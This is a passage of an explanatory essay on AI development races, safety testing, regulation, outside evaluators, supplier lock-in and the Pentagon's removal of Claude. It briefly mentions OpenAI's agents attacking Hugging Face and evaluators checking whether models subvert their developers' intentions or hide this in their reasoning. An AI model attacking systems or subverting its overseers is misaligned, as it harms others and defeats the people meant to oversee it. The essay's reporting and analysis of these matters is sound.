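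Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Public knowledge of every team's capability can also be safer than private knowledge when both capability and enmity matter little. With µ = 0.4, enmity 0.5 and two teams, the risk is 73% with public knowledge and 82% with private knowledge.

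Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when regulating a race would help. In each round of their model, careful developers take precautions, which lowers their payoff, and move at speed 1. Careless developers never take precautions and move at a higher speed, v, but each has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. A third type starts carefully and then copies its rival's last move. Developers tend to imitate whoever is doing better, so more successful practices spread.

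In a short race, the final prize is much larger than the gains along the way. If every developer is careless, they all move v times as fast, but each loses its winnings with probability p. Careful development is therefore better for the group when v(1 − p) is less than 1, or p is above 1 − 1/v. But a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize instead of half, so carelessness still spreads whenever p is below 1 − 1/(3v). With v = 1.5, carelessness spreads despite being worse for the group when p is between 33% and 78%.

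Regulation helps between the 33% and 78% thresholds, where all developers would be better off being careful but drift into carelessness. Above 78%, careless developers ruin themselves so often that others stop copying them, so a rule adds nothing. Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk, and a rule that slows everyone does harm. In a long race, the gains from each round matter more than the final prize, and careful developers usually do well without a rule. Han and colleagues found that encouraging more risk would raise welfare in a long race under some conditions.

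Taken literally, this model implies that regulating the two firms in the invented example is not worthwhile. At a 10% risk, regulation is worthwhile only if cutting corners speeds development by less than about 11%. But Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average payoff of the developers. They checked that their results hold when a setback hurts every developer in the race, but their model leaves out harm to anyone else. If harm to the public is also counted, careful development is worth requiring at much lower risks.

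Both models also leave out ordinary features of business that can favour testing. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race, but real developers compete again at the next release. Suppose the two firms in the example agree to test fully, and each will cut testing short at every later release if the other breaks the agreement once. A firm that cheats gains 12 points now and loses 8 at every later release. The agreement holds if both firms value each release at least 60% as much as the one before it. It fails if a firm thinks the present release will decide the whole race, which may be why the conditional developers in Han and colleagues' short race make no difference to the outcome. It also fails if neither firm can see what the other did.

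Neither model includes customers who pay for safety. In the example, the firm that releases first gains 20 points of the market. If customers worth 13 of those points waited for evidence of full testing, a firm that cut testing short would get 57 − 10 = 47 points and would do better by testing fully. Boudry and Friederich argued that passengers have this effect on airlines, but AI customers can reward careful testing only if they can see it.

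Reputation among staff matters too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if the top is still not safe enough, running both races at once isn't worth it. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in. The effect is probably real, but the evidence for its strength comes from Amodei, who benefits from the claim.

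### Amodei's pacing proposals and the employees' letter

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed three steps: developers would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI was speeding up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour.

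The second step addresses the prisoner's dilemma directly, because an agreement that binds both firms would raise each firm's payoff from 40 points to 48. But an agreement between rivals to hold back their products may violate competition law. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination need government support, and Știrile ProTV reports that he suggested waivers from antitrust law. A waiver would make an agreement legal, but the companies would still need a way to check that everyone was keeping to it.

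Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, outlines a law instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its five parts: risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model may help develop its successors, and safety thresholds that developers must meet before going further. The strongest of these is the power to block a model, which Amodei had already called for in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If a firm expects a failed audit to keep its model off the market, it gains nothing by finishing a week early.

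The waiting period, which might last 60 to 90 days, would limit a different advantage. A developer with a better model can use it to build the next one sooner, so a small lead may grow. If every developer must wait before using a new model this way, the lead grows more slowly and there is less to gain from being first. Tests that fit inside the wait also add no further delay to research. A rule about public releases could not limit this advantage. In Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk says that research is unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. They could still use those capabilities themselves to build the next model.

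Anthropic has adopted a weaker version on its own. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that the company waits 14 days before letting a new model help improve the capabilities of later ones, and that it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, to January 2027. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei said that no incident had triggered the training delay, so the delay is better evidence of restraint than most of the pauses earlier in the year.

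He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Rivals had not obviously slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, before announcing the hold.

A firm that waits alone risks ending up with the 28 points in the example. So far, investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic. Its shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, which cites CNBC. But one day's trading is weak evidence, especially since the company had been listed for only about a week and had a volatile start.

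No law yet requires any of this. Punto Informatico notes that the Democratic majority in the new Congress could improve a bill's chances, but President Trump could veto it. Representative Greg Casar, who told Amodei in effect that laws are better than blog posts, wants to go further. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

Employees of AI companies have also asked for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei's first essay links to. The letter alone does not change the payoffs, but its signatories might if they resign whenever a developer cuts tests short, because the example leaves out the loss of researchers. Resignations have also attracted attention. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic with bringing safety concerns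 to the general public. But the most worried people leave first, and they can then no longer see the tests or argue about them from inside the company.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators could provide reliable knowledge of how a firm tested its model, which repeated play and safety-minded customers both need. They cannot stop a release, so their findings affect the race only if somebody acts on them.

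Anthropic has gone further in giving outside evaluators access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. METR may публicly question the redactions as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

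Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Readers of an outside review therefore need to know which tier its writers were in.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs responded to Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners by saying that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, whereas six people reading everything an employee can read will spend most of their time keeping up. Others in the same article welcomed the arrangement, and one called it the best news he had seen all week.

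Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, up from the three days it had with GPT-6 Astra. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims Apollo will check: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it when used inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

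Apollo's terms are mixed. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is useful because readers then at least know where to look.

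The larger complaint is about who the evaluators can talk to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to speak to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would probably deter an employee who wants to report that managers cut a test short. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

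Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the harshest case. It points out that OpenAI approves the members of many of the research teams and admits METR's work will be narrower than METR proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but both facts are damaging regardless of who reports them. The article also recalls the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which three researchers had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. With four months, people should be able to do more of the reading themselves.

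Developers have some good reasons to limit access. Evaluators with deep access are a tempting target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key for using public models. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, developers also have reason to keep capability results private while publishing how thoroughly they tested. Rivals could then verify how careful each developer had been without learning exactly how close the race is.

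### The White House accord and the new laws

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page document with four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord.

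In the example, both firms still cut testing short when a promise carries no penalty. The accord is slightly better because bad news can also reach people who could act on it through an outside evaluator and a board committee. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method, so each company can choose its own evaluator and an easy test. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps".

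New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the market in the example were worth $10 billion, the 12 points of market share that a firm gains by cutting testing short would be worth $1.2 billion, so a $3 million fine would barely deter it. The law is useful mainly because it makes developers disclose information that courts and customers can use.

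The safety rules that developers publish can lack substance, however. California's SB 53 already requires developers to publish safety frameworks, and Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote one for the law that is separate from the policy it actually follows. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which are harder to satisfy with paperwork, but only from 2028. If developers keep releasing new models every few months, many will be on the market before the first audit.

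The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

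If the 100 points in the example are a year's revenue, a firm that cuts testing short and wins 70 of them would pay a fine of about 2 points, far too little to deter it. If Europe were the whole market, an 18% chance of a recall that took away all 70 points would make full testing the better choice. If Europe were a quarter of the market, the chance of a recall would have to be about 69%. The Commission's influence therefore depends on how much developers need European customers and whether they believe it would recall a popular model.

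### The case against slowing down

Delaying a release also delays its benefits. Amodei gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The invented game leaves such benefits out. If both firms cut testing short, they lose 16 points between them compared with full testing. If earlier access is worth 20 points to users, short testing comes out 4 points ahead overall, unless failures also hurt outsiders. Short testing adds 0.16 expected failures, so full testing is better if each failure does outsiders more than 25 points of harm. Whether delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how bad failures are for people outside the firms, which is hard to estimate and easy to overstate or understate.

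Rules can also come too early. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warned that premature regulation, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be badly designed and get in the way of progress. He wanted companies to try out rough safety practices quickly and keep revising them, as they do with products. That was a reasonable plan in 2024, and it has produced most of the practices that lawmakers now want to require. But companies can also weaken their practices when they revise them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Karnofsky's approach works better for learning how to test than for making sure that companies under pressure do so.

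One objection to delaying releases is that rivals abroad may not do the same. Trump refused to slow down, and Alberto reports that he said "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese side called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook". Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, which is longer than a single 90-day wait. But if every new generation of models lost three months, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations, unless Chinese developers also slowed down or depended on American advances. Amodei wants tighter export controls on chips to protect the lead, and Zvi thinks it is larger than Amodei admits. Neither can be sure, and the objection becomes stronger the longer the delay lasts.

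Finally, rules can entrench large firms. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's report that only developers with many lawyers could comply with Amodei's rules, and that those developers would write the rules and shut others out. He adds that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), is suspicious for nearly the opposite reason. He agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but he does not want the industry to regulate itself, and he notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

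An audit that costs every developer the same amount hurts small firms most. If it costs 5 points, a firm that earns 50 loses a tenth of its revenue and one that earns 10 loses half. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as New York does, but a small firm that catches up with the leaders will then face the full cost just as it becomes a serious competitor. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, having fewer developers usually improves safety. But the model leaves out customers, and with fewer developers, an institution that wants to replace a faulty AI system would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

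## How to work out whether an organisation can still leave its AI supplier

A choice of AI suppliers is of little use to an organisation that cannot move from one to another. To find out whether it can, it should estimate how much leaving would cost and how long it would take. Most of the cost usually comes from replacing the software, paperwork and habits that staff have built around one supplier's product, so the organisation cannot judge either figure from its right to end the contract.

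In *Coordination and Lock-In*, the economists Farrell and Klemperer (2006) trace the problem to repeated buying. A customer that will need a product for years is in effect choosing a series of purchases, but its first contract often fixes the price of only the early ones. Sellers therefore compete hard for the first sale and less hard afterwards. Farrell and Klemperer call this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing: a low price to win the customer, then a high one when leaving has become expensive. They expect it to be clearest where sellers negotiate with each customer separately, as they often do with governments and large companies.

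Many of the obstacles to switching AI suppliers are technical. Engineers connect the model to databases and other software. They write prompts, the standing instructions for each task, and adjust them until that model works well. They may also write tests that match its usual output so closely that a rival's model fails for wording a correct answer differently. Past conversations may be hard to export, and a fine-tuned copy of a model usually stays with the supplier that hosts it.

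Other obstacles are administrative. Before a US federal agency can use a new system, an official must formally accept the system's security risks by granting an authorization to operate. The contract may require minimum spending or impose a penalty for leaving early. Staff also have to learn a new product after months or years of getting used to the old one.

An organisation can depend on an AI supplier it has no contract with, which makes the dependence hard to see. When the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude in February 2026, the law firm Taft advised contractors to start by finding out where they used it (*U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, 2026). Taft warned that Claude might be embedded in other companies' software, and that firms would have to rework their tools, data pipelines and prompts.

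### What leaving would cost an invented agency

Suppose a government agency pays its AI supplier $10 million a year, and a rival offers an equally good service for $8 million. The figures are invented.

| Cost of leaving | How the agency estimates it | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Security approval | Review of the rival's system | 2.0 |
| Integrations | New connections, prompts and tests | 3.0 |
| Retraining | 1,000 staff × 20 hours × $60 an hour | 1.2 |
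| Running both systems | Six more months of the old one at $10 million a year | 5.0 |
| **Total** | | **11.2** |

Spread over three years, the $11.2 million cost of switching comes to about $3.7 million a year. The agency would save money by leaving only if its present supplier cost more than the rival by at least that much. The present supplier is already $2 million a year more expensive, so it could raise its annual price by another $1.7 million, to $11.7 million, and still keep the agency.

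The supplier could also weaken oversight instead of charging the extra $1.7 million. Suppose a yearly audit has a 30% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cost the agency $5 million. The audit is then worth $1.5 million a year. If the supplier keeps its price at $10 million but stops cooperating with audits, the agency is still slightly better off staying.

This calculation includes only the agency's own costs. If the system wrongly rejects people's benefit claims, much of the harm falls on the claimants, and an agency that looks only at its own budget will put up with even worse service.

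The result also depends on how far ahead the agency looks. At a saving of $2 million a year, the move takes 5.6 years to pay for itself, so a manager with a one-year budget would be unlikely to consider it. For the move to save money within three years, the rival would have to charge less than about $6.3 million a year, which is 37% below the present price.

Lock-in need not make the agency poorer overall. Suppose serving it costs $8 million a year, and the supplier expects to charge $11.7 million a year in years four to six. Competition for the first contract could push the price in years one to three down to about $4.3 million a year, so the agency would pay an average of $8 million a year over the six years. Farrell and Klemperer accept that competition for the whole relationship can work this well in simple models, but they think it usually works less well, because sellers often keep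 some of the later profit and distorted prices mislead customers about how much to buy and when to switch.

Even in the favourable case, the agency gets the early discount, while some of the harm from weaker audits later falls on the people its decisions affect, who had no say in the deal.

Suppliers have reasons not to exploit customers who are locked in. If a supplier charges every customer the same price, raising it for old customers also puts off new ones, who matter a great deal in a growing market. The supplier may also fear for its reputation. Lock-in is therefore better understood as a risk than as a prediction of how the supplier will behave.

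### What a supplier can refuse a customer that cannot leave

An audit right is worth little if the customer cannot enforce it. If the supplier keeps postponing the audit or hands over records with too little detail to be useful, the agency can complain, sue or leave. A lawsuit is slow, and a threat to leave is not very convincing if both sides know that leaving would cost $11.2 million.

Updates raise a similar problem. Many AI suppliers run their models on their own servers and eventually retire old versions. An agency that finds more errors in the new version can ask to keep the old one, but the supplier has little reason to agree if the agency cannot switch to another supplier. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes requiring a new legal process for any update that in effect amends the rule an agency applies. This would give agencies a good reason to delay such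 an update, but the supplier could still retire the old version.

Switching the system off is harder still if nobody has kept another way of doing the work. The agency must then choose between wrong decisions and no decisions, and may reasonably accept wrong ones for a while. Officials may also be less likely to notice faults, since they have less reason to commission a test if they cannot act on what it finds.

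The British Post Office shows how badly dependence on a computer supplier can end, although its system, Horizon, was accounting software and not AI. The Post Office began installing Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, in its branches in 1999. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing from branch accounts. The Post Office blamed the people who ran the branches, who could not inspect the system, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data. The Post Office itself relied on Fujitsu for the full transaction records, and had to pay extra if it made more than a set number of requests a year.

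The High Court ruled in 2019 that the Post Office's Horizon system had contained serious faults, and Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024. Horizon was still running the branches in 2025 because the Post Office had not managed to replace it. An organisation that needs a system every day has a strong motive to believe that it works. Dependence doesn't explain the whole scandal, though. Managers chose to prosecute, and went on defending the system when they had reason to doubt it.

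### Checks a buyer can run

The most informative check is an exit drill, in which staff move one real task to another supplier's model and record what breaks. They should choose a task with awkward connections to other software, because an easy one will make leaving look cheap. Ten people for two weeks would cost $48,000 at the invented agency's $60 an hour. If the agency has 20 integrations, its $3 million estimate allows $150,000 for each. If the drill suggested $300,000 each, the total cost of leaving would rise to $14.2 million. A drill covers only one task, without the pressure of an emergency, and its result goes out of date as engineers add new connections.

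Keeping a second supplier in use is more expensive. The agency might send it a tenth of the live work, which keeps the connections working and shows staff how the other model behaves. The agency would still have to pay $2 million for security approval, but getting that approval earlier makes a threat to leave more believable. The second supplier may be unable to take all the work at short notice. Both suppliers may also use the same underlying model or rent computers from the same company, in which case one failure could stop both, so the agency should ask about this before it signs.

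Portable data and tests are cheap by comparison. The agency keeps its own copies of prompts, records and documents in common formats, along with test cases with answers its experts have agreed on. If 500 cases take an expert half an hour each at $60 an hour, they cost $15,000. The agency can then compare any two models on its own work, including two versions of the same model. But prompts that worked with one model may need a lot of changes for another, and copies of the data do not replace a fine-tuned model.

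Audit and notice clauses require legal work and may raise the price, since the supplier gives up some freedom. The notice period should be at least as long as the agency needs to move, which a drill helps to estimate. If moving takes six months, 60 days' notice of the end of a service is about four months too short. As with any audit right, a supplier may ignore these clauses if it thinks the customer will stay anyway.

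The agency also needs a fallback without AI, such as manual work or an older, simpler program. It tests the fallback by switching off the AI system for a day. If 1,000 people work a quarter slower over eight hours, the test costs $120,000 in lost work. The fallback may only be able to handle urgent cases, and it works only while enough staff can still do the work.

Suppose the agency has made these preparations, so it already has a second supplier approved, its integrations cost half as much to move, and it needs to run both systems for only two months. Leaving would then cost about $4.4 million, or $1.5 million a year over three years. The rival's $2 million saving exceeds that, so the move is worthwhile, and the present supplier would have to cut its price to about $9.5 million to keep the agency.

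If the early approval costs $2 million and the other preparations cost $500,000 a year, the agency spends $3.5 million over three years to make leaving $6.8 million cheaper. Considering only moving costs, this is worthwhile if the agency has a better than 51% chance of leaving in that time. It can be worthwhile at much lower odds if the supplier would otherwise raise its price, or if the agency might one day need to stop a harmful system quickly.

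### When the supplier leaves: OpenAI and Cursor

A customer may have to change suppliers even if it is satisfied with its current one. Cursor is a popular AI coding tool that lets developers choose between models from several companies. SpaceX, which also owns OpenAI's rival xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor.

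OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The agreement with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November and provide no new models in the meantime.

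The notice period was 76 days, the most the contract provided for. An organisation that needed six months to move would have been about three and a half months short. The developers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor had no say in who bought Cursor, and they probably would not have learned of the risk by carefully reviewing OpenAI's reliability.

In the end OpenAI did not cut them off. On 12 November it extended access without giving a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds GPT-6 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement strengthens protections on how customers use the models and their output, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI has not explained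 why it reversed its decision, and Clubic points out that the new safeguards are too vague for outsiders to tell whether they would prevent another dispute.

For almost three weeks between the two announcements, customers could not know how long access would last. A company that had moved its work in October would have paid for an unnecessary move, but one that had done nothing was lucky that it didn't need to move.

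The cutoff would also have been less disruptive because developers had alternatives. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, notes that they could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, which are codes that connect software directly to a model and identify the account to bill. Cursor also offered other companies' models. Customers who depend on a tool built around a single model would have neither option.

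OpenAI's right to end the contract also helps oversight, because a developer that suspects a customer of misusing its model should be able to withdraw it. A rule that forced suppliers to serve every customer indefinitely would remove that power. Buyers have a better case for asking for longer notice, with an exception for serious misuse. They can also ask to be told when an intermediary that gives them access to the model changes owner.

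### What the procurement rules cover

The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-22, requires American agencies' AI contracts to include, where applicable, terms against lock-in, such as portable data and models, rights to code written under the contract, and transparent pricing. It covers contracts from tenders issued since 30 September 2025, and extensions of older contracts since then.

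Contracts must also let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months. The agency must use its own test data, which the supplier should not be able to see, because a supplier that has seen the test questions can prepare its model for them. The supplier must also provide enough access and time for the evaluation. If the supplier does the testing instead, the agency must demand results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce, where practicable.

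The memorandum is weaker on updates. It only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, or that the supplier restore the old version if the new one fails. Agencies need only consider asking for notice of new features. An agency can therefore follow the memorandum and still have no right to refuse a harmful update. The memorandum directs agencies to look for lock-in during product demonstrations, to set criteria for retiring a system where practicable, and to plan the transfer of data when a contract ends, but it does not require them to rehearse the move.

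It also has large exemptions. It does not apply to intelligence agencies, to AI bought as part of a national security system, or to common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. The rules may therefore not cover an AI assistant added to office software the agency already owns, even though it could be one of the hardest to remove.

The European Union's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers. The provider can require at most two months' notice and then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically impossible. Afterwards the customer must have at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for the switch. A hosted AI model probably counts as a cloud service, though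 the Act defines these services in general terms and does not mention AI models.

These rights would help the invented agency less than they seem to, because none of the four costs in the table is a switching fee. The agency would still have to get the rival approved, rebuild its integrations, retrain its staff and pay for both systems during the changeover. The definition of switching charges also excludes penalties for ending a contract early, so a buyer should look for those separately. The switching rules are meant for customers who choose to leave, so they would be of limited help to one whose supplier drops it.

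### The one-dollar offers and their renewal

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their AI systems to US agencies for $1 per agency, and Google offered its systems for 47 cents. They made these offers through OneGov, a programme in which the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates for the whole federal government. FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which gave about 3.4 million people access. In August Birgit Smeltzer, who runs GSA's Office of IT Products, said that prices would "eventually increase".

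GSA had a sensible reason for accepting. Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, says in MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT* that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. A trial is a better basis for a contract than a sales presentation because it shows whether the product is any good. But a year is also long enough for staff to form habits around the product and for engineers to connect other systems to it.

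The offers also fit badly with part of M-25-22, which lets agencies comparing bids reward suppliers for uniform public prices and for avoiding exclusive discounts that encourage agencies to concentrate spending on one supplier. A price of $1 is a nearly total discount, though M-25-22 did not yet apply to new contracts when the companies made the offers.

OpenAI's offer ended on 30 September 2026. Under the new agreement, agencies pay half price for what they use until the end of 2028. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that there is no platform fee or spending commitment, and that OpenAI is waiving its usual monthly charge of $15 per user. Anthropic extended its offer by a month, to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

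Suppose an agency has 1,000 users who each use $40 worth of ChatGPT a month at full price. At half price, its yearly bill rises from $1 to $240,000. The $1 price was a bargain, but the increase doesn't prove that the agency is now being overcharged. Nobody could have expected the $1 price to last, and half price may still be a good deal.

The new terms are in some ways better for oversight than the old ones. An agency that pays only for what it uses can move a tenth of its work to another supplier without paying twice for it. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), which summarises GSA's page, OpenAI must also give GSA data on usage and savings, and there is a checkpoint after one year. The agreement includes most-favoured pricing, which usually means no comparable customer gets a lower price, but that would not stop OpenAI from raising its price for everyone.

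GSA says its AI deals have saved about $1.4 billion. Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026) notes that this is GSA's own unaudited calculation against list prices. Many agencies would presumably have bought much less at list price, so the real saving is probably smaller. Showing lock-in would require finding agencies that stayed with a supplier when a rival was cheaper and at least as good. The published figures on orders and savings don't identify such agencies. The one-year checkpoint would be a good time for GSA to ask agencies what leaving would cost them.

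### The case for a single supplier

Many officials think the government has too many separate technology contracts. In FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the agency that runs Medicare, asks whether anyone would rather have 50 agencies negotiate for similar services than have one negotiate for them all. Heather Stier of GSA says fragmentation raises costs, slows modernisation and makes risks hard to manage.

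They argue mainly for a single buyer, which can still buy from several suppliers, as GSA does. A single buyer may even weaken lock-in, because a supplier that mistreats one agency risks losing many. But a bad term in a shared contract affects all the agencies that use it.

Using one supplier also has advantages. A larger order may earn a discount, and a 10% discount would save the invented agency $1 million a year. If the agency split its $2 million security budget between two suppliers, it could examine each only half as thoroughly. Each additional supplier that handles the agency's data also gives thieves another way to steal it. A sole supplier cannot blame another for a fault, so the fault is easier to understand and get repaired.

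For routine work, these advantages may well outweigh the benefit of a second supplier, as long as the agency has a fallback and its exit drill shows that it could move in reasonable time. The case for a second supplier is stronger when a fault can make someone lose their home or income. Caputo notes that federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. For those uses, it would be reasonable to pay for a second approved supplier even if the agency never expects to move.

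## What happened when the Pentagon ordered Claude removed

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, within six months. This meant changing AI suppliers across a large organisation in the middle of a war. The order resulted from a dispute over contract terms, not a fault in Claude's work. The case therefore provides little evidence about how people notice faults, but a lot about how long it takes to carry out a decision to stop using a system.

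### From the contract to the ban

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputes. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the department's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

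Anthropic already gave military users looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person deciding to attack.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every department contract for AI services permit any lawful use.

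Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger and the second as essential. They make more sense if the Pentagon badly needed Claude and could not get it on its own terms.

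Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. Hegseth went further and barred any company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws. On 5 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave its units 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* reports that she gave priority to nuclear and missile-defence systems and allowed exemptions for critical operations "where no viable alternative exists".

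### Minutes to change the model, months to change the work

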